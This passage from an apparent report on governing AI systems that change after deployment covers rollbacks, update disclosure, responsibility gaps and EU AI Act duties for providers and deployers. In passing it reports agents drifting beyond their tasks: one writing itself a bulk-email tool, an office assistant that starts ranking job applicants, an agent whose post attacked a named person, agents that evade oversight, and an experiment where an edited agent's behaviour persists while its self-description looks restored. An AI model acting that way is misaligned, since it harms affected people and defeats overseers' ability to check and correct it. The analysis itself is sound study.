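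The wording may still change. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this draft nor ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard it builds on, was final. CEN's draft is scheduled for publication in May 2027.

### Going back to an earlier version

A nurse on the ward can roll back the change by setting the threshold to 0.30, but the hospital also has to pause the routine that raised it. Otherwise, if alarms are still frequent, the routine will start raising the threshold again the following week. The hospital should also save a snapshot of the faulty version before replacing it, since a court may later want it as evidence. The rollback is itself a change, so it needs its own entry in the log. If the mix of patients has changed, the approved threshold may no longer suit the ward.

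A model that retrains every week is harder to correct. If the provider finds that the data from three weeks ago were faulty, it can't simply subtract what the model learned that week, because later updates built on it. It has to restore the weights saved before the error and repeat the later training without the faulty data, so it needs to have kept both the weights and the data. If the provider restores the weights but doesn't retrain, the model also loses everything useful it has learned since.

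### An experiment with a restored self-description file

Restoring one part of an agent may leave its behaviour largely unchanged. Tallam tested this on a small scale with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini. She gave the agent a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, then replaced that description with one containing instructions to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats.

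While the edited description was in use, users who wanted speed and confidence repeatedly messaged the agent, and it decided which of these exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

She compared four conditions on five tasks in which a hasty answer could do damage. The agent had to advise on installing a security patch when data was incomplete, handling a suspicious payment, telling a customer about a possible data breach, approving a vendor's contract and releasing a barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

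| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Strength of edited style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

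The edit and the memory together raised the strength of the edited style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description, the score fell only to 5.4. She calculated how much of the shift remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived. The agent also no longer matched its own file, scoring 3.6 instead of 7.0. Anyone who checked the agent by reading its self-description would have concluded that it was back to normal.

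This is weak evidence for any particular number. The answers all came from one model, and the judge belongs to the same family, so the two may share preferences about what makes a good answer. There were only five tasks, and Tallam gives no margin of error for these scores. The ratio also depends on which column is used, and is 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for thoroughness.

A bigger doubt is that an agent that still answers briefly may just be following user requests stored in its memory. Users had asked for short, decisive answers, and one told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. The experiment needed another condition, in which an agent kept its original description throughout and received the same messages. If that agent became equally brief, the memory, not the earlier edit, would explain the result.

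Tallam's later pilot study used software instead of the judge to compare answers. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten security questions three times under the same four conditions, and the software measured how far each answer was in meaning from the control's. On average, the reverted agents' answers were 0.78 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.80 (Claude Haiku 4.5) times as far from the control's as those of the edited agents with memory.

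But the memory in this study was a fixed set of 50 generic technical questions and answers. The agents hadn't written it under the edited description, so it couldn't carry over anything they had learned from the edit. Adding any long text to the prompt might have had the same effect. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't establish memory as the cause, and plans a study of 2,700 answers that includes agents with cleared memories and agents given irrelevant text of the same length.

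Whatever the cause, an owner who restores an agent's instructions but not its memory needs to test the agent's behaviour before assuming the rollback worked.

### What a full rollback would take

Tallam notes that restoring the file and also clearing the memory would make the agent's input identical to the control's, because the companies that run these models keep nothing between requests. So if an agent has changed only through text, its owner can in principle undo every change, as long as the same model is still available. A company that rents its model doesn't control whether it stays available, and the provider may have retired the old version.

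Restoring an agent that has been running for months usually involves more than its prompt and memory. The owner would also have to restore its tools, permissions, workflow, monitoring settings and any retrained weights, with everything taken from the same moment. If the instructions came from March and the tools from June, nobody might have tested the combination. The owner would also have to find anything the agent had set up elsewhere, such as scheduled jobs, a second agent or notes in a shared folder that it would read again the next day. The restored agent should then go through the acceptance test like any other new version.

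Even a perfect rollback can't undo what the system did while the change was in effect. A patient who deteriorated without an alert is still injured. Money transferred by a payroll agent may be recoverable, but only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. If MJ Rathbun's file had been restored to its first version, people would still have remembered the post about Scott Shambaugh. Rolling back the system also won't correct any other system that learned from its faulty outputs.

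Good records help repair the damage. The hospital could search its decision log for every patient who would have had an alert at the approved threshold of 0.30 but not at the threshold in force, and ask a doctor to review their cases. A delay also helps when actions are hard to reverse. If a bank holds an agent's payments for a day before sending them, the agent's owner has time to notice a bad change and cancel the payments.

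### Telling people that the system has changed

A rollback can confuse users as much as the original change did. Nurses learn from experience how often the ward system gives an alert and which patients it tends to miss. Either change can make that experience less reliable without the nurses knowing it.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines the problem in its title, which occurs when expert users can't say why a system now gives a different output for an input it has seen before. The information they need may not exist, may be in a technical file that a nurse can't reach during a shift, or may be too technical to help. Announcing every update would overwhelm users with messages, but without any announcements they would rely on outdated experience. Stopping all updates would keep the system from adapting as conditions change.

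Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for disclosure. The provider measures the system's behaviour in several ways at deployment and after each update, then calculates how far the results have moved from the original ones. If the distance exceeds a limit, the provider tells users, even though the system is still within its approval.

On the ward, before the heart clinic opened, the approved threshold caught 75% of deteriorating patients on beta blockers and 87.5% of the others. A threshold of 0.33 caught 70% and 85%. The simplest distance measure adds the differences, 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of 5 points, the nurses would get a message, although the overall catch rate of 82% was still acceptable.

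The rule misses some changes because it always compares the system with its first version. If the threshold returned from 0.33 to 0.30, the distance would fall to zero and nobody would get a message, yet nurses who had become used to 0.33 would suddenly see more alerts. The provider should also measure the distance from the version that users last heard about.

The paper's example is a hypothetical system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and monitor. After a software upgrade to the hospital's scanners, the provider retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who is unaware of this change keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates.

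The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose putting a short notice on the screen where the doctor makes the decision: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap would bring up a comparison with the old version. The hospital's risk managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record with test results.

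They also want proof that the hospital and its staff received and acknowledged the notice. If the provider decides an update is too small to announce, it has to document that decision so others can review it later.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented case and leaves testing whether such notices improve doctors' decisions to future work. A doctor in a hurry may dismiss the notice without reading it, and the log would still record an acknowledgement. The provider also has a reason to set the limit high, since every notice reminds customers that the product has changed. The hospital could reduce that problem by agreeing on the limit with the provider before buying the system, and by asking nurses and doctors which changes they want to know about.

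## Whether anyone can be responsible for a change nobody chose

An investigator with a complete log may still find nobody to blame. In the entry for the night the ward's alert threshold rose to 0.33, the approver line contains only "None required for this change". Two days later, a patient whose estimated risk peaked at 0.32 deteriorated without an alert.

A change nobody chose may create a *responsibility gap*, where it seems someone should be blamed for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about machines that change their own rules while in use.

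### Why a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. But the system has been changing its own parameters, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

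With an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias's argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
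2. When a machine changes its own rules during use, its maker and operator can no longer predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody else can take their place, because the machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the machine does under its new rules.

Matthias doesn't state premise 3, but his conclusion needs it.

Recent agents seem to fit premise 2 even better than elevators do. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent partly by its ability to decide when to change and what to modify, without a person approving each step. Such an agent may even rewrite parts of its procedure for changing itself. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) applies the idea of a responsibility gap to software that adapts using language models, which make the software more autonomous in ways people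 can't easily inspect.

Much depends on how much foresight premise 1 requires. The people who approved the ward system knew that it might miss up to 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients, but not which ones. Matthias doesn't think such statistical knowledge settles who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out individual errors. His standard seems too strict. A drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction without knowing which patient, and few people would excuse the company for hiding the risk.

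### Choosing to release a system that learns

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but people still blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Premise 1 assumes that people must have knowledge and control at the moment of harm to be responsible for it. For learning machines, tracing gives a reason to doubt this, because people may have had both when they decided to release the machine.

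Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. The manager can't use that unpredictability as an excuse after a crash, because the fault lay in releasing an unpredictable car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

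They also make tracing a design requirement. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it must understand its abilities and limits. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible, and be able to fulfil that role. On the ward, that person could be the doctor who accepted the change control plan for the hospital. If nobody understood how a threshold of 0.33 would affect patients, the hospital should not have switched on the weekly routine.

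Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and doubts that a safer alternative always exists. The hospital had an alternative, which was to keep the threshold at 0.30. But nurses might then have started ignoring alarms, so letting the threshold move may have been the better choice. Tracing the change back to that choice identifies someone who has to explain it, and that person may have a good explanation.

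### When people can foresee the kind of change but not its content

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer service agent that writes itself a tool for sending bulk email, which its designers did not intend. Suppose the agent then emails a refund offer to 40,000 customers when only a few should get one. Nobody could have predicted that message, but people who let an agent write its own tools can predict that it may write one that goes beyond its job, a risk the guide calls *capability creep*.

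Tracing works here if we don't describe the kind of change too broadly. Any agent might do something harmful, and if foreseeing that were enough, whoever released an agent would be to blame for everything it did. A more useful test is whether someone who foresaw the change would have known what precaution to take. In this case, the company could have denied the agent access to its full mailing list.

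What people can foresee also changes over time. Before Shao and colleagues published their experiments in 2025, a company might not have known that lessons from fixing ordinary bugs could make a coding agent more willing to write malicious code. A company that overlooks the danger today has a weaker excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar shift in how people judge software bugs. Programmers may accept an error as inevitable for years, but it looks negligent once better tools can prevent it.

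### When harmless changes add up

Suppose a different manager approved each of the ten small updates that, in an earlier example, lowered the ward system's catch rate from 85% to 75%. Each manager can truthfully say that their update made little difference. We can still trace responsibility to the person who wrote the acceptance rule, because it compared each update only with the previous version. That person should have known that small losses can accumulate, since Feng and colleagues had published simulations of the problem in 2019.

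*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, treats each update, rather than each action, as what needs approval. This creates more decisions that a harm can be traced back to, but the example of the ten managers shows that someone also has to review the combined effect of the updates.

The office assistant that gradually became a recruitment tool is a harder case, because no one wrote a rule that allowed this change. Tallam calls this *compositional drift*. She distinguishes how much an agent has changed from how much of that change people can observe, and considers an agent hard to govern when the first grows much faster than the second. The manager may then lack the knowledge that premise 1 requires at every step.

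One could still trace the harm to a failure to review the assistant's behavior. Someone should have checked every few months what it was doing, and whoever set it up should have assigned that job. But forgetting to schedule a review is a small and common fault, while the assistant may have denied dozens of applicants a fair hearing. On this account, the people responsible for oversight bear some blame, though perhaps much less than the harm seems to call for.

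### Taking responsibility in advance

People can also become responsible through a role or a promise. A government minister may resign over a mistake by an official she has never met. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne says that he and Tonkens have argued that a person can voluntarily accept blame in advance for what a robot does, and that Kiener has argued that a person can do so afterwards. If they are right, premise 1 is false, because responsibility does not always require knowledge and control.

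The hospital's medical director could accept responsibility for every threshold the weekly routine sets. The patient's family would then know whom to ask for an explanation, and the director would have a reason to study the plan before signing it. It is less clear that volunteering can make someone deserve blame. If the director did everything right, she may owe the family an explanation, an apology and help, but it would be odd to call her guilty. She also needs the power to pause the routine, because otherwise she would only be volunteering to be punished for changes she could not stop.

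Accepting responsibility afterwards depends on someone coming forward. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously, which left the victim with an explanation but no one he could hold accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses agents that may have no human operator, and proposes ways to hold the agent itself accountable, or an associated entity such as an owner "if one can be found".

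This challenges premise 3 because it looks for a way to hold the machine itself accountable. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* likewise leaves open whether the manufacturer, the operator or "the evolution mechanism itself" should be responsible for physical harm. A mechanism seems a poor candidate for blame because it cannot feel regret. Someone might still be able to suspend an agent or make it pay from its own account, but a person or company would first have to fund that account.

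### The old problem of many hands

A harm may also have no obvious culprit because so many people contributed to it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of *many hands*, one of four barriers to accountability she saw in computing. As Cooper and colleagues summarise her argument, no one in a software company makes all the decisions, several teams write different parts of a product, those parts depend on other companies' software, and the hardware can fail too. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, add that developers now build on models somebody else has trained.

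Groups can produce responsibility gaps even without a machine. Suppose a three-member hospital committee adopts an update only if it is both accurate and easy to use, and votes on each criterion separately. Anna thinks the update is both. Ben thinks it is accurate but hard to use, and Carla thinks it is easy to use but inaccurate. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the committee adopts the update although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

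Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that if such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and doesn't fragment responsibility, it must let one person decide everything. Few hospitals would want that, so they may have to accept some gaps if they want to make decisions together.

If gaps can arise this way, premise 2 overstates the role of learning. Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm through reused components is a technical challenge that people can address. Good records would help an investigator find the people behind the threshold of 0.33. But the records may not show that any of them was at fault, so the many-hands account explains part of Matthias's problem without removing it.

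Cooper and colleagues also warn against using an error rate as an excuse. At 0.33, the ward system caught 82% of deteriorating patients, above the required 80%, so the provider could call the missed patient an expected error. But people chose to accept that margin of error when they set the requirement at 80%, and they should be able to defend that choice to the patient's family.

### Four gaps with different remedies

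Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias deals with only one of four responsibility gaps, the lack of anyone who can fairly be blamed. Premise 1 is plausible for blame, but people can owe an explanation or have a duty to prevent harm even when they don't deserve blame. The table applies the four gaps to the ward.

| Gap | What is missing | Example on the ward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the missed patient | Make sure someone has the knowledge, motivation and power to prevent such harm |
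| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell the family why no alert sounded | Help staff understand the system and their own part in its decisions |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions | A public hospital depends on a vendor that keeps its method secret | Keep people in the hospital who can explain the system to the public |
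| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Engineers try to reduce alarms and leave patient safety to others | Provide training, time and a professional culture that support this duty |

A remedy for one gap can leave another open. An explanation of why the system sent no alert would help the doctor talk to the family, but it might come too late for anyone to prevent the harm. Compensation from an insurer would help the patient but wouldn't help the engineers better understand their duties.

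*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also considers the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". On the ward, someone can certainly have knowledge without control. The night nurse can learn from a perfect log that the threshold is 0.33, but she can't do much about it without access to the settings.

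Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want engineers and organisations to address all four gaps through *meaningful human control*. This requires tracing and a second condition, *tracking*, under which the people and machines together must respond to the relevant human reasons. They acknowledge that learning systems able to reprogram themselves may not meet the tracking condition. On the ward, the weekly routine responds to the number of alarms, but the hospital also cares about which patients are ill. If nobody can make the routine, or the people around it, respond to both, meaningful human control would require the hospital to switch the routine off.

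### Whether the gap matters

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Daniel Tigard belongs to the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because he thinks technology hasn't created one. One could support this view by pointing out that people respond to harm in many ways besides blame. The hospital can still explain, apologise and correct the system even when no one could have predicted the missed alert.

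Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. As Champagne reports, Königs thinks that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice leads to harm remains blameworthy, however autonomous the system is. A gap can then arise only when everyone has behaved well. If the provider, the assessor and the hospital all took proper care and the system still missed a patient, it may be correct that nobody is to blame.

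Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. He argues that if responsibility is a good thing, its absence must be bad. This isn't convincing, since a year without murders leaves no murderers to blame, and that isn't bad. His argument about evidence is better. People usually infer that a manufacturer was careless from what its product did, but they can't if nothing the manufacturer did caused the robot's action.

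But Champagne applies the idea of a responsibility gap only to robots with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet. He does not count a robot as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. By that standard, the ward system creates no gap, because its provider wrote the routine and set its limits. Champagne also thinks machine learning allows spontaneous actions that nobody expects, but an unexpected action can still have human causes.

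Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 article by Simpson and Müller that compares AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk to each person was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. They object that engineers have a settled standard of care for bridges but not for AI, and that experts who set the standard may excuse themselves too easily. On the ward, the patients had no say in the 80% minimum.

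In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Someone might agree because the ward's automatic routine spares a nurse from choosing every week between more missed patients and more alarms. But the people who designed and approved the routine have already made that choice for her, and it is still reasonable to ask them about it.

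*The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won enough agreement to settle the problem. Courts can still compensate victims, for example through strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

### Blaming the nearest person

If people can't find anyone who deserves blame, they may blame someone who doesn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's 2016 warning that responsibility gaps may strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. An injured patient's family may want to see someone punished, and punishing an alert threshold would achieve nothing. They can find the nurse on duty that night much more easily than the committee that approved the threshold's range two years earlier.

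M. C. Elish calls this error the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a possible example from March 2018, when an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who was supposed to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blaming only the operator is too simple, because Uber had chosen to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and Arizona had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. They would assign some moral blame to both Uber and the state, though the operator may still have been negligent.

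Companies can also benefit from blaming users. Cooper and colleagues argue that some manufacturers accuse users of misuse to distract from a system's unclear or misleading design. They give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

Appointing a human overseer can make this worse. The law may require one, but Matthias points out that people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too quickly, such as the controller for 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. A nurse who oversees the ward system's weekly changes has enough time, but she also needs to know when the threshold changes, how many patients the system misses, and how to pause the routine. If the hospital gives her only the title, she can't prevent the harm and mainly serves to take the blame for it.

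## What regulators require of providers and deployers

A regulator can require action without first finding anyone at fault. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and most of these duties apply before anyone is harmed.

| Situation | What the provider must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in normal use | Collect and analyse data on its performance (Article 72) | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs (Article 26) |
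| The system may break the rules or endanger people | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20) | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using it (Article 26) |
| A serious incident happens | Report and investigate it (Article 73) | Tell the provider first, then the others concerned (Article 26) |
| Somebody else substantially modifies the system | Help the new provider (Article 25) | Take over as provider, if it made the modification (Article 25) |

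### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime, closely enough to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That would cover a ward monitor that depends on another company's risk grades. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces requires only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027.

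The provider of the ward system can't do this alone, because the hospital knows which patients deteriorated. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The instructions therefore largely determine what the hospital must look for. If they mention only the number of alarms, perhaps nobody will count the patients the system missed. A provider that needs the catch rate should ask for it in the instructions.

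The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse named as overseer who can't pause the weekly routine would lack the necessary authority.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short on the ward. The hospital needs records of about 342 deteriorating patients to detect a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 80%, but at four such patients a week, six months of logs would cover only about 104.

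### Correcting a bad change

Suppose the weekly routine raises the threshold to 0.34 and the catch rate falls to 78%, below the approved 80%. Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately once it has "reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must also inform the hospitals that use the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

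"Reason to consider" seems to be a lower standard than proof. A provider that waited for a conclusive test on a single ward could wait 86 weeks. An early warning from the monitor might be enough, but a provider that recalled its product after every false alarm would lose customers.

The hospital must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions. But the system still catches 78 of every 100 deteriorating patients, and switching it off would leave the nurses with no alerts. Pausing the routine and restoring the threshold of 0.30 would probably protect patients better than switching the system off, but it isn't clear that this counts as suspending use. A hospital with a simple backup, such as a points score that nurses work out by hand, could obey the rule without leaving patients unmonitored.

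### Reporting an incident while the evidence changes

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

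For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the provider's duty to report an injury on the ward would come from medical device law. A better example of how Article 73 works is a retailer's hiring model that retrains every month without supervision. Suppose the January update starts rejecting qualified applicants because of their age, in breach of EU equality law, and the retailer notices in June and tells the provider.

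The 15-day reporting period starts on the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the January update had caused five months of harm before the period began. If nobody had looked at the results, the period would never have started, though the provider would still have broken its duty to monitor the system.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule restricts the investigators but contains no provision for a system that keeps altering itself. The hiring model could retrain in July and replace the weights that investigators need to examine. A careful provider would save a snapshot and pause retraining on the first day, then inform the authority before making the correction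 that Article 20 requires.

Most reports go to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. If the same company made both an agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, the report usually goes to the European Commission's AI Office instead. Exceptions include AI in products such as medical devices.

### How a customer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

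- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider. Under the amended Act, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

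A contract can't always settle who holds these duties. Article 25 mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently, but only in connection with names and trademarks. If a provider makes each hospital sign a promise to accept responsibility for all modifications, a regulator may give that promise little weight.

The two companies may not know that the role of provider has passed from one to the other. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act for a modifier to notify the original provider. It also doubts that a company selling a general-purpose system to many customers online could monitor what they all do with it.

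### If the system modifies itself, who is the modifier?

These rules, like EU product law, assume that somebody makes the modification. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide treats whoever makes a substantial software change as the new manufacturer. They point out that its test was written for separate events such as a firmware update, whereas an agent can drift continuously without anybody releasing a new version. They call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

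The wording of Article 25 favours keeping the original provider responsible. The article transfers the provider's role to a third party only when "they make" a substantial modification. An alert system is not a party, so if the system made the change, the original provider keeps the role. The system would still need a new conformity assessment.

Practical reasons also support this reading. The provider designed the routine, chose its limits and decided what it would learn from. It can test a correction and send it to every hospital, while a single hospital may not have an engineer who understands the model. If the hospital became the provider, the company that wrote the faulty routine would no longer be the provider of that hospital's system.

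The argument for holding the deployer accountable begins with its decision to enable retraining. If the provider delivers the ward system with retraining turned off and the hospital turns it on, the hospital has chosen a system that changes, even if it didn't choose the particular changes. The hospital may also have supplied the retraining data. If its records are full of errors, the provider may have had no way of knowing, and Article 26 already makes the hospital answerable for input data under its control.

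This argument is strong when the hospital ignored the provider's instructions, but much weaker when the provider advertised retraining as a benefit and the hospital used it as directed. If the argument held in the second case, a provider could avoid responsibility for a badly designed learning routine by leaving the customer to start it.

The instructions for use therefore seem the best place to set the boundary. The table shows how that might work, assuming each change is a substantial modification. These are inferences from the text of the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

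| What happens | Who should answer as provider |
|---|---|
| The weekly routine runs as delivered and the catch rate falls below 80% | The original provider |
| The hospital turns on retraining, as the instructions allow, and the model gets worse | Probably the original provider |
| The hospital turns on retraining although the instructions forbid it | Probably the hospital |
| The hospital retrains the model on records from a children's ward, which the instructions exclude | Probably the hospital |

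This would give providers a reason to write long lists of prohibitions. A regulator would have to disregard instructions that no hospital could realistically follow, such as a demand that staff check every patient record for errors before each weekly update.

### When the system finds itself a new purpose

The third route in Article 25, a change of intended purpose, is even harder to apply when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour. CERRE calls this route "not well-suited" to such cases.

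Much of the difficulty comes from the definition of "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In an earlier example, an office assistant that was supposed to tidy a manager's inbox gradually started ranking job applicants, but every document about it still described a general assistant. On a literal reading of the definition, its intended purpose never changed, so nobody took on the duties of a provider of recruitment software.

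A regulator could avoid that result by looking at what the assistant does. But if minor involvement in recruitment were enough, many offices would become providers. CERRE gives the examples of personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs, and university teachers who use one to write sample solutions but grade students' answers by hand. Requiring a conformity assessment from all of them would seem excessive.

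CERRE doesn't propose how the provider of such an agent and the organisation using it should share responsibility. Nannini and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the provider. If a company can't predict how customers will use its agent platform, they argue, it should either exclude high-risk uses by contract and technical means, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. A prohibition in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the agent could still easily do the prohibited work.

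Data protection law places more of the responsibility on the deployer. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on AI agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority concluded that an agent's autonomy doesn't displace legal responsibility. An organisation that deploys an agent, and decides why and by what essential means personal data is processed, remains responsible for that processing. The Dutch authority took a similar position the same month.

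So the office would probably have to answer for what its assistant did with the applicants' personal data, even though nobody told the assistant to rank them. A regulator can therefore hold an organisation to account for an agent's conduct without showing that anyone chose that conduct. This doesn't resolve the question under the AI Act, because data protection law makes the office responsible from the first day, regardless of whether or when it modified anything.

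### Whether agents with untraceable drift can be sold in the EU

Nannini and colleagues argue that nobody can lawfully place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves as it did within the limits of its assessment, and to detect when it doesn't.
2. If the drift is untraceable, the provider can do neither.
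3. The agent therefore fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or learns within a single session, is behaving as planned if the provider tested and assessed this behavior beforehand. If an agent updates its weights after deployment and the assessment didn't cover this, the update may be a substantial modification. The hardest cases are agents that build up memory across sessions, combine tools in new ways or find ways around oversight.

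The argument is most convincing for an agent whose provider keeps neither snapshots nor a change log.

The claim is less convincing if "untraceable" includes drift that is slow to show up. Even if the ward system logged every change to its threshold, the hospital would still need months or years to detect a five-point fall in the catch rate. If that delay made a system unlawful, few medical alert systems could be sold. The claim is stronger as an argument for requiring records than for requiring immediate detection.

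Even then it would exclude many products. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet published mature methods for evaluating behavioural drift in multi-agent systems. A company that wanted to comply might therefore be unable to buy or build the necessary tests. One could reply that product safety law should work this way, since a manufacturer must show that a lift is safe before selling it, even if lifts are hard to test.

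The claim about timing is weaker. The April 2026 paper describes its conclusion as "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", on the grounds that the essential requirements already bind. A more careful passage limits them to systems placed on the market "after the applicable dates". Those dates had not arrived in April, and the July amendments moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

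In October 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet stop a company from selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift. Nannini and colleagues expected the delay, since both the Council and the Parliament already supported these dates. Their paper gives December 2027 as the realistic enforcement date but advises companies to keep planning for August 2026. Their conclusion is better understood as a forecast of what the Act will require.

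Even then, the Act will generally not apply to agents sold before its high-risk rules take effect, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Banks and named people

When a duty falls on a whole company, it can easily end up being no one's responsibility in particular. The AI Act addresses this partly by requiring the provider's quality management system to include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider could use this framework to make one manager answerable for every change the ward system makes to itself, but the Act doesn't require it to.

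The Act requires named people in narrower roles. The EU's database of high-risk systems must include the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering each system. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which can be a company, and authorities can contact the representative about compliance. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and inform the authority. These rules would at least give an investigator someone to contact, which Scott Shambaugh didn't have when an unidentified person's agent attacked him.

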